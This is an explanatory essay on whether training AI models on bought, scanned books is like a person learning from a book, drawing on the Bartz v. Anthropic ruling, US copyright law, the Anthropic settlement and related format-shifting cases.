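# Is training an AI on purchased and scanned books like a person learning from a book?

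## What the comparison claims, and the terms needed to test it

AI companies train their systems on very large amounts of text, and printed books are among the better sources. A company can buy books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and use the files to train a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many authors object that companies copied their work without asking. Defenders reply that people also pay for a book, learn from it and write something new, and that nobody thinks they owe the author a second payment.

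A lawsuit against Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, put details of the practice on the public record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. From 2024 it also spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand, and its contractors stripped the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased ones, but that keeping a pirated library was not. The ruling is known as the Bartz order, after the novelist Andrea Bartz, who sued with two other authors. In it, Alsup compared training to human reading: "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts." He wrote that readers may have to pay to get hold of a book, but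 that charging them again whenever they reread it, remember it or draw on it would be "unthinkable".

The Authors Guild, an organisation of US writers, told Publishers Weekly that the analogy was "fundamentally flawed". It objected that human readers "don't make digital copies of every book they read and store them forever", and that nobody had copied so systematically or on such a scale before.

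Suppose a used paperback novel of 100,000 words costs 6 dollars. A person who hopes to write novels buys one copy, and a company that trains language models buys another. The novel's author earns nothing from either sale, because any royalty was paid when a shop first sold each copy new.

The company then uses the novel to train a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word, stored as a number. The novel contains somewhat more than 100,000 tokens, because some words take more than one token. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions. Training means adjusting the weights, over many examples, so that the model predicts text better. The examples total trillions of tokens, and the novel is roughly one ten-millionth of a single trillion.

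### The argument in premises

In its strongest form the comparison runs as follows.

1. A person may buy a book, learn from it and write new works, and owes nothing beyond the price of the copy.
2. A company that buys a book, scans it and trains a model on the file does the same in all relevant respects.
3. So the company owes nothing beyond the price of the copy.

Few people would dispute the starting point. A defender of the comparison can accept that the model may not understand or enjoy the novel, and that a scanner is not an eye, as long as differences like these don't change anyone's obligations.

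The comparison is ambiguous about whether the reader is the model or the company. An aspiring novelist pays for the book, reads it, remembers it and writes. With AI, the company pays for the paperback and owns the scan, training changes the model's weights, and customers ask for the new text. Alsup treated the model as the reader, writing in the Bartz order that Anthropic's LLMs trained on works "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", but Anthropic bought the books. A defender of the comparison can treat either one as the reader, but has to keep to the same one throughout the argument. If readers have some freedom because they are people, a company does not acquire it by making a product that resembles a reader.

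### When a likeness carries a conclusion

Alsup points to likenesses and the Authors Guild to differences, but neither list settles anything until someone explains which ones matter. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, S has some further feature Q, and therefore T also has Q or something similar. Here the source is the reader, the target is the company, and the further feature is owing nothing beyond the price of the book. The known likenesses are called the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. An argument of this form may give its conclusion some degree of support or none, but it never makes the conclusion certain.

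Bartha rejects the rule that more likenesses always mean more support. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant added a little probability. Bartha uses an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which being the same colour as another swan has the same logical structure as being congruent with another line segment. Each relation holds between a thing and itself and runs in both directions, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too, because the likeness, though real, has no bearing on flocking.

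Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, supplied what the counting rule lacks. In a 1966 book, Hesse set the source and the target side by side in two columns. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the columns, and vertical relations connect the known features within a column to the feature in question. Hesse held that the vertical relations must be causal, and that the analogy fails if the target lacks an essential property of the source. Bartha considers this too strict, because mathematicians use good analogies that involve no causation, and because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the further feature, which Bartha calls the prior association. There must also be no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference that would break that connection in the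 target.

Bartha's legal example shows how such a connection can matter more than resemblance. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee the harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane. A crane looks far more like a lift than a lift looks like ginger beer, but the reason for liability no longer applied, because the workman had been able to examine the crane and already knew of its defects.

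In a question about what somebody owes, the vertical relation is a reason, not a cause. A similarity between the reader and the company supports the comparison only if it bears on why the reader owes nothing more. By the same standard, the Guild's complaint about stored copies is decisive if reading is free because readers make no copies, but much weaker if reading is free for another reason.

Aristotle illustrates another way to find the reason behind a comparison, which is to state the general rule it assumes. Someone who argues that Athens should not fight Thebes, because the Thebans' war against their neighbours in Phocis turned out badly for Thebes, assumes that war against neighbours is an evil. The reading comparison also assumes a rule, which can be wide or narrow. "Anyone who owns a book may use it in any way that puts no copy into other hands" permits what the company did, but "Any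 person may learn from what they read" may not. Most of the disagreement is about which rule is right, and the comparison by itself does not settle that.

### What US law gives to authors and leaves to readers

US copyright consists of a list of exclusive rights, and an act outside the list needs no permission. Section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work in copies, prepare derivative works such as translations and film versions, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display the work publicly. (A sixth right concerns digital transmission of sound recordings.) Reading is not on the list, and although the law counts reading aloud as performing, doing so at home needs no permission because the right covers only public performance.

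Each right can be infringed separately. The House committee that reported on the bill in 1976 gave the example of a printer who infringes by reproducing copies without selling any. So a company's scan of the novel can infringe even if no outsider sees the file, unless an exception applies.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a copy. Section 101 of the U.S. Code's copyright title defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. "Fixed" means stable enough to last for more than a transitory duration. The House committee excluded images projected briefly on a screen or held for a moment in a computer's memory. It also treated a book as one kind of copy rather than as a work, so the novel is the work and a $6 paperback is an object that embodies it. The medium doesn't matter. The committee's notes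 mention words, numbers, punched cards and magnetic storage, which suggests that turning the novel into numbered tokens does not by itself take it outside the definition. The committee's examples of copies include periodicals, microfilm and tape recordings, but not human memory.

Copyright also protects only a book's expression, meaning the way it is worded and composed. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's copyright title leaves ideas, methods, concepts and discoveries free for anyone to use. The aspiring novelist may borrow the paperback's device of a narrator who turns out to be lying, but not the chapter in which the lie comes out. The committee wrote that even a wide departure from the original infringes if it takes the author's expression, so changing the words is not always enough.

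Buying a copy also brings the freedoms of the first sale rule. Under section 109 of the U.S. Code's copyright title, the owner of a lawful copy may resell it or otherwise dispose of it without permission, and the committee said this includes lending or destroying it. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court used Saul Bellow's novel *Herzog* as an example. Distributing copies of *Herzog* requires permission, but once someone has lawfully bought a copy, that copy may change hands freely. The rule limits the copyright holder's distribution right but not the reproduction right, so section 109 lets someone who buys a book for six dollars cut it up but does not itself permit them to scan it.

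For that the company needs a defence, and the main one is fair use. Section 107 of the U.S. Code's copyright title directs courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that portion was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

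Courts call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character, which makes the first factor weigh more toward fair use. The House committee thought no general definition of fair use was possible and courts must decide each case on its own facts. It also did not want to freeze the doctrine "during a period of rapid technological change".

Under US law, a reader needs no fair use defense, because reading infringes none of the rights in section 106. The company does need one, because it made a copy when it scanned the book. The comparison therefore cannot show that the company's acts are legally the same as a reader's. It can support the claim that the copying was fair, on the ground that it served an end like the one reading serves.

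### Four reasons why reading might be free

The simplest explanation is that reading makes no copy. When the aspiring novelist finishes the book, there is still one paperback, and no one else could pick up and read whatever has changed in the reader's head. If that is the whole explanation, it doesn't help the company, because training involves copying. Alsup recorded in the Bartz order that Anthropic copied each book selected for training so many times that it considered even estimating the number impractical.

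A stronger defense of the comparison is that readers take a book's ideas and leave its expression behind. The aspiring novelist takes from the paperback a sense of pacing, some facts about the setting and perhaps a trick for ending chapters, all of which section 102(b) leaves free to use. On this account, copies made along the way might be harmless, provided that none of the author's wording survives in what the company keeps or sells. Whether any does is a factual question about models, and the same question arises, less often, about people with very good memories.

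Readers may also have a liberty to learn that does not depend on what they copy or take. In *Choosing Metaphors*, the copyright scholar Jessica Litman describes an older understanding of copyright as a bargain in which authors received limited rights and the public was otherwise entitled to enjoy works, learn from them and reuse them. Owners never controlled reading, or "learning from and talking about and writing about a work". In *Readers' Copyright*, Litman (2011) went further and proposed that the purpose of copyright is to encourage reading. Litman expected a response between skepticism and scorn, and noted that some of copyright's most ardent supporters had insisted that users have no rights in the scheme at all.

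That dispute affects whether the liberty to learn can cover copying. If people are free to learn from books only because section 106 doesn't restrict it, that freedom adds nothing to the point about copies and ends once someone makes one. If it is a liberty in its own right, it might protect a student who writes out a long poem to memorize it. But that kind of liberty exists because reading benefits readers, so the company would have to explain why it, or its model, counts as a reader.

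The remaining explanation is economic, namely that one reader barely affects the market. The aspiring novelist may need years to finish a book, which will then be one title among a great many. The Guild's other complaint, that text from LLMs will saturate the market in which authors sell, is an objection to the comparison on this point. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summary, Alsup declined to count "an explosion of competing works" as a harm to the originals.

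These explanations are not equally sufficient on their own. Making no copy is enough to protect a private reader under US law, because reading at home exercises none of the copyright owner's rights. Having only a tiny effect on the market is not enough by itself. The committee's printer infringes before selling a single book and would have to argue fair use. Taking only ideas keeps the new novel from infringing, but does not clearly excuse a complete copy made while producing it. The comparison could therefore hold at one step and fail at another, and each step from purchase to competition tests at least one of the explanations.

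| Why reading might be free | What would break the comparison | Steps that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading makes no legal copy | The company makes or keeps a fixed copy of the novel | Scanning, learning, remembering |
| Readers take ideas and leave expression | The novel's wording survives in the model or its output | Learning, remembering |
| Readers have a liberty to learn | The liberty belongs to people, or does not extend to copying | Buying, learning, the moral argument |
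| One reader barely affects the market | One model's output displaces sales on a scale no reader could match | Competing |

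## Buying: what a purchase permits a reader and a company to do

Anthropic collected books for three years before it began buying them in bulk. Early in 2021 Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, an online collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

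The company later grew uneasy about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers, asking about licences for AI training. Alsup thought agreements might have followed if Turvey had continued the conversations, since another large technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Turvey let the conversations lapse, and his team wrote instead to distributors and retailers about buying print copies.

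Contractors turned each printed book into a PDF of page images with machine-readable text. Anthropic used only some of the scanned books for training, and it trained two of its models on different subsets. The company planned to keep all the scanned books, including those it never used for training.

In January 2026 a judge unsealed more than 4,000 pages of documents from the case. The librarian Gary Price (2026) excerpted the Washington Post's report on them in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. In a planning document, Anthropic staff had described Project Panama as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world", and they wanted to keep it secret. The company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, or, as a very rough estimate, $10 a book. It often bought in batches of tens of thousands, and its suppliers included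 the second-hand dealers Better World Books and World of Books. Staff also discussed approaching the New York Public Library or a "chronically underfunded" library, but it is not clear whether they did.

In one of the papers, a January 2023 document, an Anthropic co-founder reasoned that books could teach a model "how to write well", while web text would teach it "low quality internet speak". An aspiring novelist chooses books for much the same reason. The E-Sylum's *AI Created by Destructive Digitization* (2026) quotes the document from the same report.

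### Which other companies do this

In July 2026 booksellers told the news site 404 Media about a surge of large, anonymous orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are reportedly shredding millions of books to train models*. One seller said the surge began in April. The buyers seemed to choose titles at random and, unlike libraries, did not seem to care about price. The sellers suspected AI companies but could not confirm it, because the online marketplaces conceal who is buying. Books printed before 2022 appeal to AI companies because they contain no AI-generated text.

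ISBNdb, a database of book records, advertised a service that would source printed books for AI companies, in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, but took down the page advertising it on 30 July. 404 Media quoted ISBNdb as saying that the page was "a test of market interest" and that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *AI companies are anonymously buying and destroying millions of books* went beyond the evidence, because nobody had yet traced an anonymous order to its buyer.

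404 Media then tracked one shipment. A bookseller with an order for around 1,000 books, placed through the marketplace Biblio, agreed to put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in one of the books. Maiberg (2026) reports in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* that the book went by air from California to Milwaukee and then to a distribution warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, where it stayed for about two weeks. A truck then took it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon employees there described receiving huge shipments of books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

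An anonymous worker gave more detail in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The books included former library copies and whole pallets of Japanese books, some still sealed. Staff scanned barcodes to remove duplicates, a machine cut off the spines, and at least 20 scanners read the pages. The loose sheets then went into large boxes, too mixed up for anyone to reassemble a book.

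This is good evidence that Amazon buys books and destroys them in scanning, but the evidence about why it does so is less direct. Maiberg reports that the scans are AI training data, but the worker remembered people at the warehouse saying at first that the scans were for Kindles, Amazon's e-readers. An Amazon spokesperson told Maiberg that the company buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use", without mentioning AI.

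Anthropic is the only company that court records show buying print books, scanning them and training on them. The buyers behind the other anonymous orders are still unknown. Publishers have sued Google, alleging that it used millions of copyrighted books to develop its Gemini models, but that is a different accusation from buying print copies and cutting them up.

### Where the six dollars go

In the running example, the reader and the company each pay $6 for a used paperback, and the bookseller keeps all of the money. The first sale rule lets both do as they like with the physical copy.

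Other ways of getting the novel pay the author differently. Suppose a new copy costs $18 and the author's contract gives a royalty of 7.5 per cent of the cover price, or $1.35.

| How someone gets the novel | What the author receives | What the transaction permits |
|---|---|---|
| Used copy, $6 | Nothing from this sale | Keeping, lending, reselling or destroying the paper |
| New copy, $18 | $1.35 | The same |
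| US library loan | Nothing for the loan, though the library's copy earned a royalty if the library bought it new | Reading it and giving it back |
| Training licence | A share of whatever fee the publisher or author negotiates | Copying for training, within the licence's terms |

Authors earn the same from the sale of a book whether the buyer is a person or a company. As critics point out, they earned nothing when Anthropic bought used copies, but they also earn nothing when a person buys a used copy. Alsup wrote in the Bartz order that Anthropic bought its print copies "fair and square", and the authors who sued did not complain that it had failed to pay for those copies.

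The price of a printed book does not depend on what the buyer will gain from it. An author might still want to charge a company more than a reader, since a single copy can go into training several models and Claude was bringing in over a billion dollars a year by the time of the ruling. Alsup accepted that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than for print ones if the law had stopped it from converting print copies to digital. But he cited *Kirtsaeng*, in which the Supreme Court let a student resell textbooks bought cheaply abroad and found nothing in the Constitution's copyright clause that entitles copyright owners to charge different purchasers different prices for the same book.

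A film studio pays the same price for a paperback as a commuter does, but it must negotiate separately if it wants to film the novel. Buying the paperback does not include the author's exclusive rights to adapt or reproduce the novel.

A reader doesn't need the right to copy a book, but the company needs permission to scan it and again to copy the file for training. Without a licence, it has to rely on fair use for both. Turvey's emails to publishers were about buying that permission. Whether copyright law recognises the loss of such fees as a harm is a question about markets. Defenders are right that the company paid for the book, but it paid for a printed copy, and the authors object to the further copies the company made from it.

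### Why the source of a copy matters

Anthropic made a version of the argument that, if a used book earns its author nothing, the author is no worse off when a company downloads the text from a pirate site. It told the court that it could have borrowed copies from a library, as Google did for its scanning project, or bought used ones without paying the authors. Alsup replied that it had done neither, and "instead it stole the works".

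A second-hand sale transfers a copy that somebody bought new, and the seller no longer has it, whereas a pirate download creates an additional copy. If a million people want a novel, the used paperbacks run out and some of them buy new ones, but a pirate site can supply all of them. A single download causes the author no obvious loss, but nobody could sell books for long if everyone were free to use the pirate site.

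Anthropic's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that having a research purpose does not entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they want, because that "would destroy the academic publishing market". Alsup agreed, and added that a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". The comparison with a reader counts against the company here, because a reader has no right to a pirated copy either.

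Alsup ruled on the narrower ground that Anthropic had built a permanent, general-purpose library of pirated books, including books it never trained on and books it had finished with. He treated building the library as a use in its own right and a substitute for buying copies, and held that later training on some of the books did not excuse it. He also doubted that any company could show that it needed to pirate a book that was on sale, even if it used the file at once for training and then deleted it, but his holding does not cover that case.

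Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, then bought and scanned a print copy. Alsup wrote that buying a work later does not undo the damages for pirating it.

### What the settlement paid for

A trial over the pirated copies was due to begin in December 2025, but the parties settled first for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Anthropic denied wrongdoing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* gives the range of damages under the Copyright Act as $200 to $150,000 per work. For the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement, damages at trial could have reached about $72 billion, while a finding of fair use would have meant no damages.

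The settlement's list of books is far shorter than seven million, partly because the downloads included many duplicates. Many other downloaded books did not qualify for payment, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published book, or Amazon's equivalent. Its copyright also had to be registered in the US within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

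News reports often describe the money as compensation for training Claude. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for example, said that Anthropic would pay after using pirated copies to train the chatbot. The claims that went forward concerned downloading and keeping the files. Alsup had already held that training was fair use, and Anthropic stated in the agreement that nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. (Alsup did record that it had trained some models on parts of those collections.)

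According to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the authors, the agreement does not license future training either, and authors can still sue over anything a model writes or over acts after 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries and any copies of them. It does not have to destroy scanned copies, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*.

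Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she overruled objections that the sum was too small and cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the listed books. Some rightsholders opted out and are still suing Anthropic separately, and two law firms have appealed over their exclusion from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

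In November 2026 the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, would go out in the week of the 23rd. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they began arriving that week at $2,203.56 per book, which implies a total of about $3,150 per book. The last $450 million was originally due in September 2027, but *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing has brought the date forward.

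Buying used copies of all 482,000 books at $6 each would have cost Anthropic less than $3 million, about a five-hundredth of the settlement, and the authors would have received nothing from those sales.

### Destroying the paper

The first sale rule allows a reader to destroy a paperback, but few readers do. The aspiring novelist will probably keep the book, or give or sell it to somebody else who can then read it. When the company scraps its copy, one fewer remains in circulation. The company cannot easily replace that copy by lending the scan, because sending the file to a borrower would create another copy.

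The author has little reason to complain when a company destroys the books it scans, because fewer used copies mean slightly less competition for new ones. Alsup allowed the scans partly because each file replaced a printed book that no longer existed, which gives the company a legal motive to destroy the paper copies. Any loss falls on other readers, especially those who want out-of-print books. The Amazon worker told 404 Media that some of the books looked rare, and objected to the scanning because "they're reducing the amount of available copies for other people".

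On 21 August 2026 a group of civil society organisations took this concern to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Their letter, the Demand Progress Education Fund's *AI Industry's "Hoard-and-Destroy" Practice of Bulk Acquiring and Destroying Physical Books* (2026), claims that destructive scanning can leave a company's private file as "potentially the only surviving version" of a work. It mentions small-press, foreign and out-of-print books that no one has digitised and no public collection holds. It also argues that the Bartz order gives no protection here, because the court dealt with copyright and never considered competition law.

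The letter's legal theory is input foreclosure, in which a dominant firm keeps rivals from getting something they need to compete. Text written by people before chatbots existed is valuable for training, and nobody can produce more of it. If a company buys the last copy of a book, scans it and pulps it, no rival can train on that book. The letter asks the FTC to find out how large the practice is, how many of the destroyed books were the last or nearly the last copies, and whether rivals, researchers and the public are losing access.

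The organisations admit that the public record does not show how often a destroyed book is among the last surviving copies, and they call this question "the crux of our request". Without an answer, the competition argument is weak. A rival that wants an ordinary paperback can buy another copy. Even the last copy of a book would be a tiny part of the trillions of tokens a model trains on, so a company would have to destroy the last copies of many books before rivals noticed the shortage. The cultural argument applies even if only one work is lost.

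Booksellers' observations are mixed on whether bulk buying threatens rare books. FlowingData quotes a 404 Media report in which one seller noticed that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. That suggests buyers are working from lists of ISBNs, which publishers adopted only around 1970, so unique older volumes are less likely to be destroyed. But many obscure books from small presses have ISBNs, and a buyer who works methodically through the list will eventually reach them. The barcode checks at Amazon's warehouse weed out books the company already has, which spares common titles but doesn't protect scarce ones.

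The companies may already have most of the information needed to count the titles they acquired that no library holds. Anthropic catalogued the books it acquired, and Amazon's staff scan books' barcodes before cutting them. An investigator with access to those records could check them against library catalogues.

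## Scanning: whether turning paper into a file resembles anything a reader does

A person can read a paperback without making anything that US law would call a copy. To train a model on the same book, a company first has to turn it into a file, and a file on a disk lasts long enough to meet section 101's definition of a copy. Anthropic meant to keep its scans permanently. One can imagine a machine that instead photographs a page, adjusts the model's weights and deletes the picture within a second.

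A company scanning a book is therefore closer to a person scanning their own book than to a person reading it. Suppose the aspiring novelist cuts up the $6 paperback, scans the pages and keeps the file on a tablet to search for every passage in which the narrator lies. The novelist has made a copy. Some countries have a private copying exception for acts of this kind, but US law has no general one for books, so the novelist must rely on fair use, just as the company does. Publishers have little reason to sue over one scanned paperback, and the law on the subject comes from disputes about companies, libraries and makers of recording equipment.

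### The reasoning in the Bartz order

Anthropic argued that scanning the books was fair use because training required the files. The authors who sued replied that scanning was a separate step and needed its own justification. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with the authors that it needed one, but found that it had one.

Judge Alsup reasoned that anyone who buys a printed book may keep it permanently, so Anthropic was already entitled to one copy of each book it bought. Its contractors made one file from each book and threw away the paper, so the library held the same number of copies as before. No evidence suggested that anyone outside the company had seen or received a file.

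Scanning gave Anthropic files that took up less space than the books and that staff could search. Alsup classed these advantages as properties of "the frame around the work" or as information about the work. The author created neither, so in his view a company that gains only storage and searchability takes nothing that copyright reserves to the author.

Alsup checked scanning against the exclusive rights. The reproduction right was the most difficult, since a scan plainly reproduces the book, but he thought it an "unusual situation" for one copy to replace another entirely. He did not think scanning involved the right to prepare derivative works, because it neither adds nor removes content. The authors had also said they were not suing under that right. The distribution right did not help the authors either, because the files stayed in the library.

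Alsup found that the first of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the copying, strongly favoured Anthropic. The amount copied also favoured it, because keeping a whole book in another format requires copying all of it. The expressive nature of the books weighed slightly against it. He called the market factor neutral, even assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have bought digital copies from the authors, because he did not think the Copyright Act entitled them to those sales. The authors also feared that digital copies would leak more easily than paper ones. He answered that there was no sign of this in the record, and that they could sue over any copies that did leak.

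The holding on scanning is separate from the one on training, and narrower. It covers scanned books that Anthropic never used for training, which the training holding does not, but it doesn't cover copies that engineers later make from the scans. An appeals court could reject either holding and uphold the other. If it rejected only the one on training, companies might be free to keep scanned libraries but not to train on them.

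### The cases Alsup relied on

None of his main precedents involved a company that swapped its own books for files, so each supports only part of the argument.

The closest support for comparing scanning to something a reader does is an aside in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1992), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Texaco, the oil company that lost the case, had three subscriptions to the journal *Catalysis* for hundreds of scientists. One of them, Chickering, photocopied whole articles for his files. He said he wanted something slim to carry home, write on and take into the laboratory, where chemicals might damage the original.

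Judge Pierre Leval wrote that copying an article onto metal to resist heat, or onto microfilm to save space, "might be a persuasive transformative use". He also thought the argument for an extra laboratory copy might have had considerable force if Chickering, a Texaco scientist, had been the only subscriber and user. That hypothetical subscriber is much like the novelist with the scanned paperback. But Texaco's photocopying mainly gave many scientists their own copies from a few subscriptions, and Leval ruled against the company. The appeals court affirmed, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc* page.

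The microfilm remark helps Anthropic, whose files did save space, but the rest of the case helps it less. Only one person at a time can read a printed book, while many people can read a single file on a shared server at once, and Alsup recorded that "hundreds of engineers" had access to the library. He did not weigh this difference in his holding on the scans, but he did refuse to approve copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had not given the court enough evidence about them.

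Alsup's second precedent was the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder. The Court held that taping a television programme at home to watch later was fair use, even though viewers copied the whole programme and added nothing to it. Alsup stressed that the Court expected most viewers not to pass their tapes on to others. But the Court also relied on home taping being private and non-commercial. Reviewing the case law in 1992, Leval thought a copier could win the first factor either by transforming the work or by copying it non-commercially for a socially accepted purpose.

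Alsup called commercial status "indicative, not dispositive", and courts now generally treat it that way. Still, if format shifting turns out not to be transformative, the aspiring novelist can fall back on the second way but Anthropic cannot, which makes the company's case much harder.

On search, Alsup cited the Google Books case to support the idea that changing a book from print to digital is transformative when it reveals information about the book. Google had scanned books from university libraries and let the public search the text and see short snippets, which an appeals court held in 2015 was fair use. Anthropic's staff also searched their library, and the company built tools to help them. But this search was for Anthropic's own employees, while the public could use Google's to find out which books mentioned a subject.

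His use of *Kirtsaeng*, the Supreme Court's textbook resale case, is the weakest part of his argument. The student in that case resold printed books without copying them, so the decision does not show that buyers may make the more expensive version themselves.

### Courts that rejected similar arguments

The Authors Guild said in Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* that treating training on either scanned or pirated books as fair use contradicted established copyright law. On the scanning itself, the authors' side could point to three decisions by New York federal courts that the Bartz order does not cite.

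ReDigi ran a market for second-hand iTunes songs. Its software divided a song into small blocks, copied each block, deleted that block from the seller's computer and sent it on, so that the whole song never existed in two places at once. ReDigi compared this to a train leaving one station and arriving at another. Record companies sued, and in 2018 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for them. The court reasoned that the song was now stored on a new object, ReDigi's server, which made it a new copy regardless of what happened to the old one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* summary records a judgment of $3.5 million against the company.

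Leval wrote that opinion too, 26 years after his remark about microfilm. The two are consistent, because whether somebody made a copy and whether fair use excuses it are separate questions. On the first question, *ReDigi* undermines any suggestion that Anthropic merely moved its books from one form to another, because a PDF is a new object even if the paper book is destroyed.

ReDigi's fair use defense failed because the company sold songs to people who might otherwise have bought them from the record companies. The court said in a footnote that if ReDigi had copied a song solely to store it for its owner, the copying would probably have been fair use, as in the Betamax case. That reasoning protects the novelist's tablet, and it may also protect Anthropic's library as long as the library is used only to store books.

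The conflict is sharper with *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, scanned printed books and lent the scans online for free. A partner organisation got most of the paper copies from Better World Books, the dealer that later supplied Anthropic, and stored them after scanning in shipping containers where nobody could borrow them. Except for twelve weeks during the pandemic, the Archive lent no more copies of a title at once than it or its partner libraries had on paper. Four publishers sued over 127 books and won.

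The Archive had argued, much as Alsup later would, that a file that stands in for a shelved book does not harm the author. The court replied that digitising a written work "is not transformative", because it changes only the object that carries the work. It called a novel turned into an e-book a standard example of a derivative work, a phrase it took from the Google Books decision. It also repeated from *ReDigi* that a copier cannot escape the statute by "efforts to nullify its consequences". It quoted the appeal decision in *Texaco* to support its point about the object. Alsup cites a different passage from that decision, which suggests that making an article less bulky might tilt the first factor towards the copier.

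The Archive lent its scans to the public, while Anthropic showed its scans to nobody outside the company. The Archive had 5.9 million users, who borrowed about 70,000 books a day, and its files served the same purpose as the e-books that publishers license to libraries. If copyright is mainly concerned with who supplies reading copies to the public, it makes sense that the Archive lost and Anthropic won, even though the Archive is a charity that helped people to read.

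Despite that difference, the two courts still disagree about what a buyer of a paper book has bought. One of the Archive's presentations to libraries included the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!", which also fairly describes what Anthropic saved by scanning. The Second Circuit treats the e-book as a second product that belongs to the publisher, while Alsup treats the file as the same purchase in a more convenient form. Most publishers would disagree with Alsup, but most readers who have scanned a book or copied a CD to a computer would probably agree with him.

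Anthropic's method of collecting books has a precedent in the music business. In January 2000 MP3.com launched a streaming service after buying tens of thousands of CDs and copying them to its servers. Subscribers who put their own CD into the computer for a few seconds, or bought one from a partner shop, could then listen to the company's copy from anywhere. MP3.com defended this as a "space shift". In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.*, Rakoff (2000) rejected the defence because the company had only repackaged the recordings to send them through another medium.

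MP3.com played its copies to customers, so its case differs from Anthropic's in the same way the Archive's does. Rakoff's reasoning about markets is harder to reconcile with the Bartz order. MP3.com argued that its service could only increase CD sales. Rakoff answered that increased sales would not give it the right to take over another market derived from copying the recordings, even one the owners had not yet entered. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's scanning reduced the authors' digital sales to some extent, but held that the loss did not count.

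Alsup sits in California, so he must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions but not those from New York. The Ninth Circuit has been friendlier to people who copy what they own. In 1999 it described copying music from one's own computer to a portable player as a typical personal use consistent with copyright law, though it was interpreting a statute on home audio recording, not the fair use section. Two years later it rejected the same argument from Napster, a file-sharing service whose users passed enormous numbers of copies to strangers.

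### What the Copyright Office said about owners

In all three New York cases, someone outside the company received the work. The cases don't settle whether format shifting is lawful whenever the copy stays with the owner, and in 2012 the Copyright Office was not willing to say that it is.

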